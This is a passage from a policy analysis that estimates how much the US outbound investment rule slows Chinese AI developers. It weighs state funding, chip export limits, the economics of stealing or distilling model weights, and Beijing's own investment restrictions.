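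Some American money may still have been in the round. AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* notes that American pension funds and endowments have been major backers of venture funds that invest in China. A list of the funds in a round doesn't show whose money they invest. Part 850 also still allows payments under some commitments made before 2025.

Developers can also raise money by listing their shares. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026), which covers funding up to April 2026, identifies Hong Kong as the main place where Chinese AI companies now list. Americans can generally buy shares that already trade there, so a developer that lists regains some access to American capital.

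Young companies have had a much harder time than DeepSeek. PitchBook estimates that early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025. Most American investments had been venture investments, so the departure of American investors probably hurt these companies most. The rule could therefore matter a good deal to small start-ups but hardly at all to the Chinese developers closest to the American frontier.

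### Can state funds replace American investors?

The Wilson Center's *360° View of Outbound Investment Executive Order* argues that China can easily replace American capital and that the knowledge venture investors bring matters more. It also predicts that Chinese start-ups will try to get that knowledge without the money.

A study of an earlier shock supports the first part of this. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) examines venture funding in China during the trade war using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to a shock with the change over the same period in a less exposed group. If funding fell by 30 percent in heavily exposed industries and by 10 percent in the others, for example, the estimated effect of the trade war would be the extra 20 percentage points. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slump, would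 cancel out.

A study of the trade war found that independent funds invested less in the industries more exposed to it, partly because they had less chance of selling their stakes at a profit. Government funds didn't reduce their rate of investment, and they supplied more follow-on money. A trade war isn't an investment ban, and the study covered many industries besides AI, but it suggests that state investors are willing to keep investing when private ones pull back.

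In China, the government often invests in AI companies before private funds do. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that government funds backed companies that looked weaker but later grew faster than those private funds chose, and that private funds tended to follow government ones. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the same work by Stanford's SCCEI, reports that 71 percent of AI companies with both kinds of investor got government money first. It cautions that the gains may not justify the cost.

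Government-affiliated investors' share of funding rounds also rose from under 5 percent to roughly 16 percent in about a decade, according to KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*. But government funds may be worse at making foreign introductions, which Treasury thinks are part of what American investors provide.

Investors from allied countries could also fill the gap. In Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms*, Luong urges Washington to discuss this with its allies. According to the Congressional Research Service, some American business groups support the programme's tailored approach but fear that foreign firms will take any market share that American firms lose in China.

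None of these studies measures the effect of Part 850, and no other published study seems to have isolated it. SCCEI's *Young Researcher Workshop* (2025) lists a study by Yikai Cao of how export controls, a different policy, affect Chinese venture funding. A researcher could compare Chinese AI companies just above and just below the prohibition threshold, before and after January 2025. That would be difficult, because few companies are near the threshold and many investors had left before the rule began.

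### An illustrative bound

Without such a study, simple arithmetic can at least show what would have to be true for the rule to matter a lot:

fall in funding = American share without the rule × portion that nobody replaces

The American share has to be the share of funding Americans would have provided without the rule. Nobody can observe that, so the table below is illustrative and tries four values. It also converts each fall in funding into a delay, assuming that a developer's compute falls in proportion to its funding and would otherwise double every year. The delay in years is then log₂(1 ÷ (1 − fall)), so a developer that loses half its funding reaches any given amount of compute a year late.

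| American share without the rule | Portion not replaced | Fall in funding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, Dealroom's upper limit for all start-ups in early 2025 | Half | 1% | 5 days |
| 7.1%, the share of all foreign investors in AI in 2025 | Half | 3.6% | 19 days |
| 20%, roughly the share in all start-ups in 2017–2018 | Half | 10% | 8 weeks |
| 37%, the value of every AI deal with an American in it, 2015–2021 | All | 37% | 8 months |

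The last row is an extreme case because it counts Chinese investors' money as American whenever an American joined the deal, and assumes that nobody replaces any of it. The first two rows may be too low, because the shares in 2025 already reflect the rule and investors' fear of it. The third row seems high for the industry as a whole, since it assumes that American investors would otherwise have returned to where they were before relations soured.

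The calculation also leaves out intangible benefits. Suppose the help that comes with an American dollar is worth as much as the dollar, and no other investor provides it. In the third row, the industry would lose all the help that came with the American 20 percent, and half of that money. Its funding and help together would fall by a quarter, and the delay would be about five months instead of eight weeks.

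The case for a large effect therefore depends heavily on how much that help is worth, for which the evidence is poor. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments Regarding the Proposed Rule Pertaining to US Investments*, written for more than 270 American companies, asked Treasury for examples of such help speeding up a Chinese company's work, but the final rule gave none.

### Chips or money

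A developer that loses funding may not lose any compute, because American export controls limit which chips it can buy. In Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026), an analyst at the consultancy Ankura argues that DeepSeek can't get the best American chips and so has no reason to match its American rivals' computing budgets.

Suppose the Shanghai developer has $200 million to spend on chips, but its suppliers can deliver only $150 million worth. If it loses the Delaware fund's $24 million, it still has $176 million, which is enough to buy every chip available. It would have to lose more than $50 million before it trained on less compute.

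DeepSeek appears to be in a similar position. Yicai cites earlier reports that the company first sought 50 billion yuan in its second round, then doubled the target because so many investors wanted to take part. A company that can turn investors away isn't as short of money as the rationale for an investment ban assumes.

A developer that is short of good chips can still use money to buy more of the weaker ones and pay engineers to make better use of them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip made to comply with American export rules, for V3 and R1. DeepSeek's V4 model runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder. Mint reports that DeepSeek plans to spend some of the new money on computing infrastructure, so it evidently expects to find chips to buy.

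American developers also have far more money than Chinese ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, and Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in May 2026. If Washington relaxed its chip controls, money might limit Chinese developers more than the supply of chips, and the investment rule would then matter more than it does now. Money is probably already the limit for a start-up that rents a few hundred ordinary chips.

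### What it costs to steal and use a model

It is doubtful that a poorer developer would be less able to steal weights, because theft may cost the developer little. Ding copied Google's files while Google was paying his salary. A Chinese intelligence service that broke into the Seattle company would use government money, not venture capital. Money could matter if a private developer bribed an employee or hired criminals, but a well-placed insider might still be cheap compared with a training run.

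Running a stolen model doesn't cost much either, at least on a small scale. At $2 per chip-hour, the sixteen or so chips that the Seattle model needs would cost about $280,000 a year. The Shanghai developer could pay that without the Delaware fund's money, and so could many far smaller companies.

Improving the model costs more. The Seattle company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train it, which would cost about $185 million at the same price on chips that average 6 × 10^14 operations a second. Training the stolen model further with a tenth as much compute would cost the Shanghai developer about $18.5 million. Losing a $24 million investment could prevent that if no one replaced the money and the developer had no other funds.

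The rule is therefore more likely to limit what a developer does with stolen weights than to keep it from getting them. It could lead the developer to improve the model less and serve fewer customers. It would do little to stop anyone from using a single copy to plan cyberattacks or look for weaknesses in other companies' software, and those uses may matter most for weight security.

### Reasons to steal

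A shortage of money can also make theft more attractive. In the example above, training a model like Seattle's costs $185 million, while running and improving a stolen copy costs less than $19 million. A developer with $300 million can afford either. If it loses half its funding, it can still afford to use a stolen copy but not to train its own model.

The same reasoning applies to distillation, and there the evidence suggests that money isn't the main motive. The biggest campaign Anthropic reported was by Alibaba, one of China's largest companies. DeepSeek closed its $7.4 billion funding round between Anthropic's February and September disclosures, and if Anthropic's counts are right, it asked Claude far more questions after the round than before.

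A shortage of chips explains this pattern better than a shortage of money, though money may still have an effect, since a company that had raised nothing might have distilled even more. Distillation can save a developer compute on experiments. A stolen model could too, because the developer could study and improve it instead of repeating the original training run. If scarcity does push Chinese developers towards theft, export controls on chips probably contribute more to that than the investment rule does.

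The rule could matter more for one group: young companies that were relying on American venture money and have no rich founder or state backer. They have the strongest financial reason to take a shortcut, such as using stolen weights. They are also the least likely to be able to break into a well-defended American laboratory, though they could buy weights that someone else had stolen.

### What a thief gains when the gap is small

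The value of a stolen model to a developer also depends on how far behind the developer is. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the frontier. Chinese developers publish some of the most capable open models, and The Decoder describes DeepSeek's V4 as the largest open-weights model up to that time.

If the Shanghai developer is four months behind, stealing the best model on the American market would give it roughly what it could expect to build or download four months later. Planning the theft might take longer than that, and the developer would still need time to get the model running. It would also risk sanctions and criminal charges. Four months' progress seems a small gain for that effort and risk, though a military or intelligence service might value it more than a company would.

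But the gap understates the gain from theft. A theft saves compute as well as time, which matters to a developer short of chips. The thief might take an unreleased American model, which could be well ahead of anything on sale. The gap is also an overall estimate, and a developer that is close behind in mathematics might be much further behind in hacking. And if distillation helps keep the gap small, better defences against it could widen the gap and make the weights a more attractive target.

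The outbound rule would have the same effect if it worked. Suppose it slowed Chinese developers by eight weeks, as in the third row of the table. The gap would grow from four months to nearly six, so stealing a model would move a Chinese developer ahead by almost 50 percent more than before. The rule would weaken Chinese developers but slightly increase the reward for theft. Both effects would be small if the delay were only days or weeks.

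### What American investors no longer see

American investors in a Chinese developer learn things about it, so the United States also loses some information when they invest less. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, review evidence on the reverse case, foreign investment in American start-ups. They conclude that this investment causes measurable flows of knowledge across borders, and that restricting it reduces the capital available to start-ups.

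Their work concerns American rules on inbound investment, so it applies here only by analogy. But if foreign investors can learn from American start-ups, American investors can presumably learn from Chinese ones. If the Delaware fund had no stake in the Shanghai developer, its partners wouldn't see the developer's accounts.

An American investor might still meet Chinese founders without funding them. The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country's AI Prowess Rises* reports that American venture capitalists have sharply cut their investments in Chinese start-ups, but many still take weeks-long trips there to meet founders. These visits can give the Americans a general idea of what Chinese developers are doing. The founders can also get advice and contacts, much as the Wilson Center predicted.

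### Beijing's own restrictions

China first responded to the American rule by trying to keep foreign money coming in. *Trump's Election Victory* (2024), a Chinese commentary published in translation by Watching America, describes Beijing's easing of its rules for foreign strategic investors in November 2024, a few days after Treasury issued Part 850.

By April 2026 China's approach to AI had changed. According to AsiaOne, Chinese regulators told several private technology companies, including the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. Regulators also didn't want TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to approve sales of existing shares to Americans without permission. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the Chinese Embassy in Washington said it was unfamiliar with the matter.

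If the report is right, the American rule now adds little for these companies, because Beijing would keep most American money out anyway. The proposed Part 851 would also have less effect, because Chinese regulators already want to prevent some of the investments it would ban.

Beijing followed this with rules on overseas investment, announced after it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) reports that the rules also cover services, such as sending technical experts or running training programmes abroad. Joint ventures, technology licences and shared research could need additional approvals. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics says the rules mainly target Chinese companies and investors that might move sensitive technology out of Beijing's reach.

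These rules could make it harder for Chinese engineers to work abroad. More of them would then stay with Chinese developers, which would weaken the American rule's effect on talent and offset part of what Washington hopes to achieve. The Chinese rules may also reduce contact between Chinese and American companies, including joint ventures through which an American company might have handed over its weights.

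China could go further. On 24 October 2026, two days after Treasury published its proposal, the Chinese commerce ministry urged Washington to drop it. *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026) reports that the ministry said the proposal contradicted what the two presidents had agreed, and that China reserved the right to take unspecified countermeasures.

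American companies that operate in China are the most exposed to such measures. The US-China Business Council warned in 2024 that its members could face regulation from both sides, and urged Washington not to copy China's system of approving overseas investments. Rhodium Group sees the proposal as a sign that competition with China limits Trump's willingness to make deals, and thinks it should worry any company that had taken his deal-making as permission to form AI partnerships with Chinese firms. That warning may do more to protect model weights than the loss of American capital, because a company that drops its plans for a Chinese partnership has no reason to send the partner a model, whether or not its investment would have mattered to the partner.
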